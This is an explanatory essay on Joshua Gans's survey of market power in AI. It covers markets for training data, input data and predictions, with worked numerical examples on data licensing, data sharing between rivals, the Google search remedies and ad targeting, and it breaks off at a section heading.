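# Joshua Gans on market power in artificial intelligence

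## The paper and its three markets

In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, surveys economic theory on when firms that supply AI gain and keep market power. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper in March 2024, and a later version appears in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Economics* (2026). Gans divides the supply of AI into three markets, for training data, input data and AI predictions, and argues that much depends on whether firms can trade data with one another.

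Market power is a firm's ability to keep its prices above the competitive level, or its quality below it, without losing its customers to rivals. Most firms have a little of it for a while, but lasting market power needs an explanation, because high profits attract new firms (entrants) that have a reason to undercut the firm already in the market (the incumbent). The standard explanation is a barrier to entry, a cost or obstacle that an entrant faces and the incumbent does not, or no longer does. A patent is one example. In AI the obvious candidate is data, since a firm that has served customers for years holds records that a new firm lacks.

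The survey concerns competition among those who supply AI. AI's effect on competition in other markets is a separate subject. For instance, pricing software at rival petrol stations might learn to keep prices high without anyone agreeing to it, and that would be a problem even if hundreds of firms sold such software.

### AI as prediction

In slides for an October 2024 talk, Gans defined prediction as using information one has to generate information one doesn't have. This includes information about the present, as when a system reads a scan to predict whether a tumour is there. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Gans had already written two books based on this idea with the economists Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, *Prediction Machines* and *Power and Prediction*.

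If AI is prediction, then progress in AI is a fall in the cost of prediction. Lower costs usually help competition, so the worry about market power is slightly puzzling. Catherine Tucker makes this point in *How does competition policy need to change in a world of AI*, and argues that the traditional tools of competition policy stand up well. Gans's slides also begin with the point that new technology usually improves competition, and give transport, energy, information technology and the internet as examples. He then writes, in capitals, that this time it's different. He concludes, much more mildly, that research on the subject is in its infancy and that the competition arguments are "if anything, more nuanced" for AI.

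The definition also leaves out the role of compute, the processing power that goes into building a model. Maximilian Kasy (2026), in *Book review*, discusses Gans's textbook *The Microeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, which rests on the same idea. In the textbook's models, a person has to make a decision without knowing a fact that affects the payoff, and the AI supplies a signal about that fact. Kasy thinks the approach is fruitful but some distance from the technology. Machine learning researchers typically build systems that make the decision themselves, and they have measured how performance improves with more data and compute. Kasy is writing about the textbook, but his point about data and compute also applies to the survey. If a good prediction takes both, a rival that manages to buy the data may still lack the compute to match the incumbent.

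### One forecast in three markets

A small example, which is not Gans's own, shows how the three markets fit together. A shop orders strawberries every morning. It buys each punnet for $1, sells it for $3, and throws away anything unsold at closing time. Customers want 40 punnets on half of all days and 80 on the other half, and the shop can't tell in advance which it will be. It does best by ordering 80 every day, which earns it $160 on a busy day and $40 on a slow one, or $100 on average. With a perfect forecast, it would order only 40 on slow days and make $80 on each, raising the average to $120. The forecast is therefore worth $20 a day to this shop, which is the most anyone can charge the shop for it.

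To build a forecasting system, a supplier needs training data. For strawberries, this means several years of daily sales from this shop, and preferably from many others, along with anything that might explain them, such as the weather, the weekday, the price or a street festival. The supplier starts with a formula full of adjustable numbers and has a computer adjust them until the formula's errors on the past days are as small as possible. After that, the system can run without the old records. An entrant with no records has nothing to adjust its formula against. It can try to get some, and *Selling Training Data* (2026), a theoretical study of how a monopoly seller should design and price such data, lists the usual ways: license an existing dataset, obtain data through a partnership, or commission a data supplier to collect and label examples.

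A firm must still feed the finished system input data for each prediction, such as tomorrow's expected temperature, the price on the sign, or how fast strawberries sold this afternoon. Input data goes out of date quickly. Yesterday's temperature is of little help with tomorrow's order, whereas a sales record from two years ago may still be good for training. The same number can serve as either kind of data, depending on how it is used. This afternoon's sales are input data tonight and become training data next month, when the supplier rebuilds its system.

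The distinction between training data and input data matters because a shortage of each does a different kind of damage. In his slides, Gans links training data to the threat of new rivals, and says that sharing input data changes how intensely firms compete within a market but not the structure of that market. The strawberry case mostly supports this. A firm without sales records has no product, while a firm that has a working system but lacks this afternoon's sales figures has a somewhat worse product and stays in business. But if one company ran the tills in every shop and let no other forecaster see the current figures, the lack of input data could keep entrants out too.

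In the third market the supplier sells the forecast itself. Suppose that running the system costs next to nothing once it exists. A supplier with no rival can charge the shop nearly the full $20 a day. If two suppliers offer equally perfect forecasts, each gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to zero, and the shop keeps the benefit. Now suppose the second supplier's forecast is right on only four days out of five, for both kinds of day. A shop that follows it makes $108 a day on average, so this forecast is worth $8 a day. Even if the second supplier gives it away, the first can charge a little under $12 a day and keep the customer.

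That $12 is market power in the sense defined above. In the example, its only cause is that the better forecaster has data the other lacks, which may be a longer sales record or today's till data. A regulator who looked only at the market for forecasts would see one firm charging more than its costs for a better product. To find out whether anyone could catch up, the regulator would have to look at the two data markets.

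### The claim about trade in data

Gans's main claim in the survey is that the operation of markets for data will be a key factor in whether market power emerges and persists. A data market here is any arrangement through which one firm can buy or license data that another holds, including a private contract between two companies.

In the strawberry case, if the weaker supplier can license the missing records, its forecasts improve, the quality gap closes and the $12 shrinks. The first supplier may still have earned a good return during its lead, but the lead lasts only as long as it takes a rival to buy the data and rebuild. If nobody will license the records, the weaker supplier has to gather its own. To do that it needs shops as customers, but they can already get a better forecast elsewhere, so it may stay behind for years.

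Unlike most things whose owners enjoy market power, data is non-rival, which means that many firms can use it at once without using it up. If a competitor gets a copy of the sales records, the original supplier's system works exactly as before. Nothing physical prevents every forecaster from training on the same records, so any shortage comes from the holders' choices. They may well choose not to sell, since a buyer could use the data to displace the seller.

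The phrase "across firm boundaries" also matters, because data moves inside a company without any market. A company that makes tills, collects the sales figures and sells forecasts does not need to buy from anyone. *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence (Gans, 2024/2026)*, a wiki's summary of the working paper, reports that Gans raises this case without resolving it. He suggests that the advantages of a firm in two or three of the markets may reinforce one another, and that a challenger may then have to enter all of them at once. This seems the most important open question in the scheme, because many large technology companies are integrated in this way.

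Gans's claim is also conditional on data being able to move between firms, and he leaves open how freely it moves today. Alden Abbott and Satya Marar of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, address that question in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2025). They argue that thriving data markets already give developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) access to open-source and commercial training data, so access to data is not currently a barrier to entry. If they are right, this would be consistent with Gans's claim, because his condition would be met in that industry for now. But much depends on which data is for sale. A forecaster may be able to buy weather archives from a dozen vendors but not the one thing it needs, its rival's sales records. Trade also does not always favour the weaker firm, because an incumbent with more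 money can buy an exclusive licence and shut the others out.

### What kind of evidence a survey offers

In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a post on his Substack newsletter, Gans accurately calls the paper "a technical survey paper". (Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the popular account of the argument in that post, as Gans explains at the end.) The paper mostly surveys mathematical models, several of them older than the present AI boom. They include models of competing firms that decide whether to share what they know, and of platforms that sell advertising. The paper contains no measurements of prices, profits or market shares. A model of this kind can establish that a mechanism works under stated assumptions, but finding out how much of a company's profit is due to that mechanism requires data.

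*Competition in the age of AI*, which the OECD published in July 2026, draws on several firm-level datasets. Firms that adopted non-generative AI showed no significant increase in market power. Sales tended to be more concentrated where AI innovation was concentrated among a few firms. The evidence on generative AI was descriptive and pointed to openings for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms with stronger existing capabilities. None of this tests Gans's claim. The first result is about firms that use AI, whereas his survey is about firms that supply it. The second is a correlation that would look much the same whether the leading innovators owed their position to data that nobody else could buy, to talent or to money. A proper test would compare markets where firms can license one another's data with otherwise similar markets where they cannot.

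The working paper *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence (Gans, 2024/2026)* discloses Gans's antitrust consulting through the firm Charles River Associates and his equity or advisory ties to AI start-ups.

### From the working paper to the journal

The journal version appeared online on 6 May 2026, a little over two years after the working paper. It covers the same three markets, but the claim about data has changed somewhat. Gans wrote about markets for data in 2024, and the 2026 version broadens this to the mobility of data between firms, with data markets as one route among others. The broader term can include data that moves without a sale, as when a customer takes its own records from one supplier to the next.

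The second change is larger. The abstract of the working paper names data as the only ingredient of market power. It does not mention compute, distribution (the channels through which an AI product reaches its users) or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The text of the October 2024 slides also omits compute and open models, but it does discuss advertising platforms and the scarcity of space on them, which is a distribution problem. By 2026, Gans argues that the effect of data mobility on competition depends on how open the models are and on bottlenecks that interact with data mobility, including compute, the scarcity of users' attention and the design of platforms. He treats these factors as conditions that affect how much the trade in data helps keep a market open, rather than as separate markets in his scheme.

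The revision changes little for the strawberry forecast, because an ordinary computer can fit that formula in an afternoon. It matters much more for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that firms adapt to many tasks, because a company could license every dataset it wanted and still lack the chips to train on them.

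## Training data: why an incumbent may refuse to sell

Data is non-rival, so a firm could sell copies of its records at almost no cost to itself, yet firms often keep them private. Self-driving car companies, for instance, each collect their own driving data and don't share it.

That example comes from Jones and Tonetti's *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2019). They explain it by fear of creative destruction, in which a new firm displaces an old one by doing the same job better. In his slides, Gans gives the same reason for firms' reluctance to sell training data.

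In Jones and Tonetti's model, every sale a firm makes also produces a unit of data, and data makes firms more productive. A firm uses all of its own data and decides what share of it to sell to others. Selling data brings in money, but it also raises the risk that another firm takes over the seller's business. This risk grows with the square of the share sold, so the first few records add almost no risk and each further record adds more. The firm therefore typically sells some of its data but not all of it. Their solution implies that if the risk at any given share becomes four times as large, the firm sells half as much.

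Hoarding here means selling less data than would be good for society. Jones and Tonetti describe software that diagnoses skin cancer from images. A hospital can train it on its own patients' images, but software trained on images from every hospital in the country could help doctors everywhere. However, the money a single hospital would earn from its images may be too little to persuade it to sell them.

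Jones and Tonetti assume a link between selling data and losing the business rather than deriving it from competition between the seller and a particular buyer. Their model therefore doesn't help identify which sales are dangerous. A much simpler calculation is enough for that.

### What a sale costs the seller

In an invented example, a monopolist earns 100 a year. A rival with the monopolist's data could enter with an equally good product, and competition would leave each firm with 40. The rival would pay at most 40 for the data, but the monopolist would lose 60 from the rival's entry, so no price suits both and no sale occurs. Together, the two firms would earn 20 less than the monopolist does alone because customers would pay lower prices, but customers are not party to the negotiation.

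The strawberry forecasts are an extreme case. When two firms offer equally perfect forecasts, competition drives the price close to zero, so selling the missing records would cost the seller its whole profit and earn the buyer almost nothing.

If the products differ enough for each firm to earn 60 after entry, perhaps because one suits supermarkets and the other suits market stalls, the monopolist loses only 40 by selling. The rival will pay up to 60, so any price between 40 and 60 leaves both better off. In general, a sale is profitable when the two firms' combined profit afterwards exceeds the monopolist's profit before. The sales we observe will therefore tend to be those that threaten the seller least, so a busy data market is rather weak evidence that a direct competitor could buy the data it needs.

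This arithmetic assumes a flat fee. If the rival instead pays the incumbent for each customer it serves, it can't profitably cut its price below that payment. Prices stay high and the incumbent may profit from the sale, although customers then gain much less from it.

A data owner outside the market, such as a publisher with a large archive, has no AI profits to protect and could sell to everyone. In the earlier case, where each firm earns 40 after entry, an entrant that needs the archive will pay up to 40 for it. But the incumbent will pay up to 60 for an exclusive licence, because it would lose that much if the entrant got in. The incumbent can therefore outbid the entrant even if it already has enough data and never uses the archive.

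Excluding an entrant costs more when several owners have data it could use. With two such archives, the incumbent must buy both and offer more than 40 for each, and it won't spend over 80 to protect 60. Gans's slides include an inequality of the same form, from work by Prat and Valletti on incumbents that buy up advertising space so that an entrant can't reach customers. Blocking is profitable only if π_m − π_c > Jπ_c, where π_m is monopoly profit, π_c is each firm's profit after entry and J is the number of advertising platforms. If J is read as the number of owners with interchangeable data, the risk of exclusion is greatest when the data has no close substitute.

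Exclusive contracts could also undermine the remedy that Jones and Tonetti favour, which is to give consumers ownership of the data about them. In their numerical examples, consumers sell to many firms and the outcome is close to the best possible. But Jones and Tonetti assume that consumers cannot sell exclusively to one firm. They acknowledge that an incumbent would like to buy exclusive access, that individual consumers would sell it at the right price, and that the hoarding would then return. Consumer ownership therefore needs a ban on exclusive deals, or something with the same effect, to prevent hoarding.

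### Learning from one's own customers

So far the data has been a fixed stock, but in many AI products customers generate more of it every day, and a firm without customers has no such supply. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) use the term "data-enabled learning" for the way a product improves through data from its own customers. The improvement may attract more customers, who then generate more data. Hagiu and Wright (2023), the version in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, also covers privacy rules and what they call "killer data acquisitions".

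They distinguish two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, data from some customers improves the product for others, as when data from drivers' phones improves Google Maps' traffic predictions for everyone. Within-user learning improves a product only for the person who uses it. A Nest thermostat that has learned when its owner likes the bedroom warm doesn't help the neighbours, but it gives the owner a reason not to switch brands.

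In the model, an incumbent and an entrant compete on price in every period, and whichever makes the better offer serves everybody. A product's value to a customer is its basic quality plus the value of what the firm has learned from past sales, up to a ceiling. The entrant wins if its basic quality exceeds the incumbent's by at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δ^j × [f_I(N_I + j) − f_E(N_E + j)], summed over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

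N_I and N_E are the numbers of periods in which the incumbent and the entrant have already sold. The functions f_I and f_E give the value of what each firm has learned by then, up to that firm's ceiling. The factor δ is the weight on a dollar next period relative to a dollar now. Δ averages the incumbent's learning advantage over the whole future, with the near future counting most, and treats each firm's learning as if that firm wins every period from now on.

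Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9 and the incumbent has learned all it can, which adds $10 to the value of its product, while the entrant has learned nothing. If the entrant needs one period of sales to catch up, Δ is only $1, so an entrant whose basic product is $1 better wins even though its whole product is $9 worse at the start. If catching up takes five periods and the entrant's product doesn't improve until the end of them, Δ is about $4.10. With twenty such periods, it is about $8.80. The incumbent has the same data in all three cases, and Δ rises only because the entrant takes longer to learn.

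The entrant wins by selling below cost until it has caught up. The model makes this easier by assuming that the entrant can fund its losses and that neither firm has fixed costs of staying in business. Under these assumptions, Hagiu and Wright prove that the firm that creates more value over time wins. Customers may still do badly, because the winner only has to match the loser's best offer and keeps the rest of the value it creates.

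The condition for winning is the same for both kinds of learning, but the winner earns more from learning across users. A thermostat buyer who thinks ahead knows she'll be harder to lure away later, so she wants a lower price now. A driver choosing a map can't bargain this way, because her own choice doesn't noticeably affect how good the map becomes.

Learning curves are often S-shaped. The first data is nearly useless, then each addition helps a lot, and eventually more data adds little. If a new technique lets two firms learn from less data, which one gains depends on how much data they already have. If neither has enough to improve its product, the technique helps the firm that is ahead, because its extra data starts to improve its product sooner. If both are already on the steep part of the curve, it helps the firm that is behind, because the leader will soon reach the point where more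 data adds little.

The little evidence these authors cite on actual curves suggests that the curves flatten. Jones and Tonetti report a study by Bajari and colleagues of Amazon's retail sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it, so four times the history brought only twice the improvement. Adding more products in the same category hardly helped. For the strawberry forecaster, this would mean that a few years of records are worth having but that a tenth year gives the incumbent little further advantage. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, say that better AI and public datasets have removed most of the value of a firm's own customer data in speech recognition.

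Customers' beliefs matter when a product keeps improving while people use it, or when it learns both within and across users. A customer then cares which product other people will choose. If everyone expects everyone else to stay with the incumbent, they may all stay, even though they'd be better off moving together. Hagiu and Wright find that such beliefs let the incumbent win too often. If each addition to the entrant's data helps less than the last, they find that the distortion is greatest when the entrant has most to learn. They doubt that this is common, because few people choose software by predicting how much strangers' data will improve it. They also say it is usually easier to buy data than to acquire customers. But Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, makes an exception for incumbents with unique customer data, which he considers rare. He also warns that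 a language model customised on one company's internal use can be costly for that company to leave.

### When forced sharing hurts customers

If the incumbent won't sell its data, a court or legislature could require it to share. An obvious objection is that firms will collect less data if they must give it away. Hagiu and Wright raise another, that the entrant may stop competing for customers once it expects to get the data anyway.

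In the earlier example, learning is worth $10 and takes one period, and the entrant's basic product is $5 better, so its product starts out $5 worse overall than the incumbent's. Without a sharing rule, the entrant sells at $5 below cost for one period to match the incumbent's best offer. After that, its product is $5 better overall and it earns $5 a period. From the start, customers get as good a deal as the incumbent could offer by selling at cost.

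Now suppose a rule will give the entrant the data at the end of the first period, whoever wins that period. The entrant has no reason to take a loss, so it prices at cost. The incumbent can then keep the customers while charging $5 above cost. Customers are $5 worse off in that period and no better off later.

The result depends on the entrant's basic product being good enough to make competing worthwhile. If the two basic products are equal, an entrant that caught up would earn nothing, since identical products sell at cost, so it doesn't try. Without a sharing rule, the incumbent then charges $10 above cost forever. With the rule, that margin disappears after one period. The incumbent would also never sell its data voluntarily in this case. Forced sharing therefore looks most useful where the entrant had little hope of buying the data or of winning enough customers to replace it.

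Hagiu and Wright point out that privacy rules can go wrong in a similar way. A rule that slows every firm's collection of new data does little harm to a firm that has already learned what it needs, but holds back a firm that is trying to catch up.

### Who sells training data, and for how much

AI developers do buy data, sometimes for large sums. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) collects deals from public announcements, company filings and press reports. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper group, is worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. OpenAI pays Dotdash Meredith, a magazine publisher, $16 million a year, and Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for what its users have written. HarperCollins licenses books at $5,000 a title and splits the money equally with the author. Video sells for $1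 to $4 a minute.

Publishers have continued to sign deals with AI companies. In November 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year agreement. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026), an article on an investors' website, describes Anthropic's deal with the Associated Press after years of relying on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Yahoo became the first company to take out a collective licence to publishers' content. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) says the scheme takes account of how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether it names the publisher. If small developers are offered the same terms, a licence of this kind could help them in particular, since they would not have to negotiate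 with each publisher.

Most of these sellers are publishers that don't compete with the buyers in selling foundation models, as one would expect from the 100-and-40 arithmetic. A newspaper group gives up no AI profits when it licenses its archive, but a leading chatbot company might give up a lot if it sold its users' conversations to a competitor. The list of deals could therefore grow very long without any AI company selling such records to a rival.

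The trade in data may also be moving away from training. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals, sees training becoming a smaller part of them. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, describes a growing market for content that finished models use to answer questions, which makes that content input data.

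Pachal also finds that the buyers set the price. Publishers have begun to organise in response. The New York Times has joined SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI licences (Tobitt 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Others sue first, as the Brazilian newspaper Folha did before settling with OpenAI for a commercial deal (Tobitt 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). Low content prices hurt publishers but help entrants that can get the same price as Google or OpenAI.

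### Is data a barrier to entry?

Abbott and Marar deny that access to data is currently a barrier. They are responding to regulators, including the US Federal Trade Commission, who worry that large technology companies will use data from their other services to shut out competing developers. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, Abbott (2026) adds that a cost or an advantage counts as a barrier for competition law only if it is a durable obstacle that keeps rivals from entering, growing and disciplining the incumbent.

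*Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that dominant companies use data to extend their power. It criticises competition authorities for examining products one at a time even though data flows between them. An OECD policy brief describes the market for foundation models as fairly dynamic, but lists data and hardware among the concentrated segments in which incumbents may become entrenched.

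Abbott is right that a price is not automatically a barrier. If Reddit charges every developer $60 million a year, the incumbent pays it too. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that most licences are non-exclusive, which counts against the idea that incumbents are buying up data to keep it from rivals. But they also say that exclusivity raises the price, and cite the News Corp deal as an example.

Even an open licence can exclude small companies, because a flat fee costs them more per user. A fee of $50 million a year comes to ten cents per user for a company with 500 million users but $100 per user for one with 500,000. An entrant today may also have to pay for material that the incumbent took for free, because early developers collected much of the public web without paying and many site owners have since restricted automated copying. This cost is a barrier to entry in the ordinary sense, since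 the incumbent no longer faces it.

Selling information poses another obstacle, because a buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it and may then have a copy. Sellers therefore show little, so buyers can't tell good data from bad. Buyers may also be unable to find out whether the seller had the right to sell. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that these problems keep the market fragmented and give brokers a large role. A company with lawyers and long-standing suppliers will cope better than a new one.

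On balance, Abbott and Marar have a good case for text, images and video that outsiders own and that have substitutes. Their case is much weaker for a product's records of its users, which an entrant usually can't buy and can't collect without users of its own.

### Compelled access: the Google search case

Search queries and clicks are records of this kind. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His remedies decision of September 2025 requires Google to share certain data from its search index, the catalogue of web pages behind its results, and certain data on how people interact with those results, but not its advertising data. Only "qualified competitors" may receive the data. They must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show a plan to invest and compete in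 the market.

That last condition is relevant to Hagiu and Wright's worry about entrants that wait for free data, because a company must show that it intends to compete before it gets any. But a company can produce a plan more easily than it can offer a low price, so the condition will only work if somebody checks what recipients do after they get the data.

The evidence is mixed on how much the data would help. Hagiu and Wright cite work by Schaefer and colleagues showing that search results improve with more data on earlier searches, especially personalised data. But Chiou and Tucker, whose study Jones and Tonetti summarise, found little evidence that the length of time search engines keep their records has a large effect on accuracy. Both findings could be true if only recent searches are valuable, in which case rivals would need regular deliveries of new data.

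Some critics think the remedies are too mild, whatever the data is worth. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that the judges in this case and a separate one on advertising technology found that Google broke the law and then left its competitive weapons in place. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

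By late 2026 both sides had appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, a practice Mehta allowed, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. If Google succeeds, the duty to share data would lose its legal basis. The two sides agreed to ask for a quick hearing, as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

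Meanwhile, Google and the enforcers are still arguing in the lower court about what the existing order means. Google complains that the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond what the court had in mind, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Delay matters in Hagiu and Wright's model because forced sharing does its harm while entrants expect the data but don't yet have it. But an entrant that expects a very long wait has less reason to hold back and may as well start competing for users now.

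## Input data and predictions: competition among firms already in the market

According to Gans, sharing input data affects how intensely firms compete but not how many firms are in the market. Economists studied this kind of sharing long before the AI boom, in models where each rival knows something about demand and chooses whether to reveal it. Gans cites Vives (1984) and Raith (1996) for the finding that firms might share voluntarily, which is surprising given how reluctant an incumbent is to sell training data to a possible entrant.

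### When rivals share what they know about demand

Vives found that the answer depends on whether firms compete by choosing quantities or prices. An invented example shows why. Two growers bring strawberries to the same wholesale market. The price of a crate starts at $12 on a busy day and $6 on a slow day, and falls by $1 for every hundred crates they bring in total. Busy and slow days are equally likely, and growing costs nothing. One grower can see from an order feed which kind of day is coming.

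If she keeps the feed to herself, she brings 450 crates on busy days and 150 on slow ones, while her rival always brings 300. She earns $1,125 a day on average and he earns $900. If she shares it, both bring 400 crates on busy days and 200 on slow ones, and each earns $1,000 a day on average. Sharing loses her $125 a day and gains him only $100, so he can't profitably pay her enough to share.

Now suppose the two are shops that sell slightly different strawberries and compete on price. Each shop's daily sales, in hundreds of crates, equal a base of 12 on busy days or 6 on slow ones, minus its own price in dollars, plus half its rival's price. If only one shop has the feed, it charges $7.50 on busy days and $4.50 on slow ones, while the other always charges $6. The informed shop earns $3,825 a day on average, and the other earns $3,600. If they share the feed, both charge $8 on busy days and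 $4 on slow ones, and each earns $4,000 on average. The informed shop would therefore give its data away, because it earns more when its rival has the data too.

The difference is how the rival reacts to good news. A grower who learns that the day will be busy brings more crates, which pushes down the price for both. A shop that learns the same thing raises its price, which sends some customers to the other shop.

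As Gans's point implies, no firm enters or leaves the market in either case. But the shops' customers do worse when the shops share data. They buy the same number of crates on average, but they get fewer on busy days and pay $8,000 a day in total instead of $7,425. Free exchange of data between rivals is therefore not always a sign of healthy competition. The example has only two shops, though. Gans (2022) finds in *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* that where no firm is large enough to move the price, AI that predicts demand generally lowers prices in the long run.

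All of this assumes that the informed firm decides whether to share before it sees the data, and then keeps to its decision. If the informed shop could decide each morning after seeing the data, it would announce a busy day, because it earns $6,400 against an informed rival and $5,625 against an uninformed one. It would say nothing on a slow day, because it earns $1,600 if the rival knows but $2,025 if the rival still charges $6.

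If a rival knew that the shop always had the data, it would take silence to mean a slow day, so the shop would gain nothing by hiding one. But data feeds sometimes fail, so the shop can hide some slow days because its rival knows the feed might be down. Citing Jansen (2008), Gans therefore says that firms share less data if they can't commit to sharing it in advance, and even less if they have more market power. A firm can commit by sending the data automatically, before anyone there has looked at it.

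### Two opposite effects of better data

Firms use data for much more than forecasting demand. De Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *Data and Competition*, offer a way to sort these uses without a new model for each. Every firm chooses how good a deal to offer its customers, which they call u. It then earns r(u, δ) from each customer, where δ is the quality of its data. Better data always raises r for a given u. With D as the number of customers, and leaving rivals' offers unchanged, better data leads the firm to offer a better deal if

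(∂D/∂u) × (∂r/∂δ) + D × (∂²r/∂u∂δ) > 0.

The first term is the mark-up effect. Data makes each customer more profitable, so the firm has more reason to attract customers with a good offer. The second is the surplus-extraction effect, which depends on whether data makes it more or less costly for the firm to give customers a larger share of the benefit.

A streaming service that uses viewing records to recommend films illustrates the mark-up effect in isolation. If better recommendations make a subscription worth $2 more a month, the service could raise its price by $2 and leave subscribers no worse off. But each subscriber would then bring in $2 more, which gives the service a reason to attract more of them, so it raises the price by less than $2.

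Grocery coupons illustrate the other effect. In another invented example, a shopper who buys everything at one store would pay up to $10 for some products and up to $6 for an equal number of others. If the store must set one price for everything, a price of $10 earns it $10 from each pair of products, one of each kind, because she buys only the one she values more. At $6 she buys both, so the store earns $12 and she is $4 better off. Once the store learns from loyalty-card records which products she values less, it can charge $10 for everything and send her a $4 coupon for each of those products. It then earns $16 and she gains nothing. The store used to earn $2 more by leaving her $4 better off, but now that it has the data, doing so would lower its earnings by $4.

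The mark-up effect is still present because the shopper has become a more valuable customer. But de Cornière and Taylor prove that, in their version of this case, the extraction effect is larger, so better data makes the store's offer worse. They assume that shoppers become more sensitive to price as prices rise. They also leave out markets where firms use data to target discounts at customers who live nearer to a rival. In those markets, personalised prices often make competition fiercer.

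The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to share search data with rivals. In de Cornière and Taylor's framework, such a rule helps customers if the recipient uses the data to improve its product. If a law instead made one grocery chain give its loyalty-card records to another, both chains might offer worse deals. Hagiu and Wright identified a different danger, that an entrant stops competing because it expects free data.

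The framework also qualifies Gans's claim about the number of firms. If input data makes an incumbent compete harder, a potential entrant can expect less profit and may stay out. Entry is more attractive when the incumbent uses its data for coupons. The uses of data that are best for customers today are therefore also the most likely to deter new firms later.

In an interview, PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative*, De Cornière concludes from this that competition agencies should probably not accuse a firm of exploiting its customers and excluding its rivals at the same time. That seems right for a single use of data, but a large company can use its data to improve one product and to exploit customers of another. He also says that a merger is more likely to benefit consumers if the firms can't trade data without one. If they can, the merged company may instead stop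 selling data to other firms that had been buying it. Whether firms can trade data is also Gans's central question, but here the absence of trade is an argument for a merger.

### Selling predictions to advertisers

Advertising is the prediction market that economists have studied most. An advertiser wants to know who is likely to buy its product, and will pay for an answer. Bergemann and Bonatti (2015), in *Selling Cookies*, model the sale of such information person by person. (A cookie is a small file in which a website records what a visitor does.)

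In the simplest version of their model, reaching a person is worth between $0 and $1 to the advertiser, with all values equally likely, and an ad costs c. If an ad costs 10 cents, an advertiser without data would show it to everyone, so data only helps it avoid the few people worth less than that. If an ad costs 90 cents, an advertiser without data wouldn't advertise at all, so data only helps it find the few people worth more. Data is most useful between these extremes. A monopoly seller of data charges half of c or half of 1 − c per person, whichever is smaller. That is 5 cents when an ad costs 10 or 90 cents, and 25 cents when it costs 50 cents.

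Bergemann and Bonatti find that several sellers charge more per record than a monopolist would if each has exclusive data on different people. Suppose an advertiser buys data on its best prospects and treats everybody else alike. The more good prospects it picks out, the worse the remaining people are on average, and the less it spends on reaching them. A good prospect who is still among them is then more likely to be missed, so data about that person becomes more valuable. A low price for one record therefore increases demand for the others. Separate sellers charge more because they don't take this effect into account, as a monopolist does.

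The same thing happens whenever buyers need several kinds of data together. Suppose strawberry forecasters need both a weather feed and a till feed, and neither is useful alone. The amounts forecasters would pay for the pair are again spread evenly, from $0 to $12 a day. One owner of both feeds would charge $6 for the pair and sell to half of the forecasters. Two separate owners would each charge $4, so the pair would cost $8 and only a third of forecasters would buy it. Together, the two owners would earn less than the single owner, so separate ownership is worse for both the owners and the forecasters.

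If the sellers have copies of the same data, competition pushes the price down. The price therefore depends less on the number of sellers than on whether one seller's records can replace another's.

### When prediction is worth nothing to a platform

Athey and Gans (2009) show in *The Impact of Targeting Technology on Advertising Markets and Media Competition* that better prediction can be worth nothing to a platform that sells ads. They model a general newspaper that learns to show local ads to local readers. Gans's slides restate the model in terms of products.

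There are k products, and N people want each one. Advertisers value reaching the right person at v, which varies evenly between 0 and 1. Without prediction, an ad reaches the right person one time in k, so it is worth v/k, and an advertiser needs Nk ads to reach all its potential customers. With perfect prediction, each ad is worth v and N ads are enough.

A platform with ad space a per person has Nka ads to sell. Without prediction, that is enough for a share a of all advertisers. The platform sells to exactly that share by pricing each ad at (1 − a)/k, for a profit of (1 − a)Na. With prediction, the same space serves a share ka of advertisers at a price of 1 − ka, for a profit of (1 − ka)Nka.

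Both formulas peak at N/4, the first when a is 1/2 and the second when a is 1/(2k). A platform that can choose its ad space freely therefore earns the same with or without prediction. Without prediction, it compensates for not knowing who wants what by showing everyone more ads.

This stops working when space is scarce. With four products and a cap of 0.125 ads per person, profit is about 0.109N without prediction and 0.25N with it. A cap makes sense because screens are small and people leave sites that are full of ads. With four products, though, a platform that had to fill more than 0.2 ads per person would lose from prediction, because it would have to cut its price to attract advertisers who value ads very little.

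So a platform gains from prediction mainly when attention is scarce. Athey and Gans also expect targeting to favour general outlets over local ones. A Boston newspaper used to have an advantage with Boston advertisers because its readers lived there, but a national site can now show those advertisers' ads to the same people. They think this shift will be smaller than the improvement in targeting suggests, because a general outlet that targets its ads also reduces its ad space.

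### Buying ads to keep a rival out

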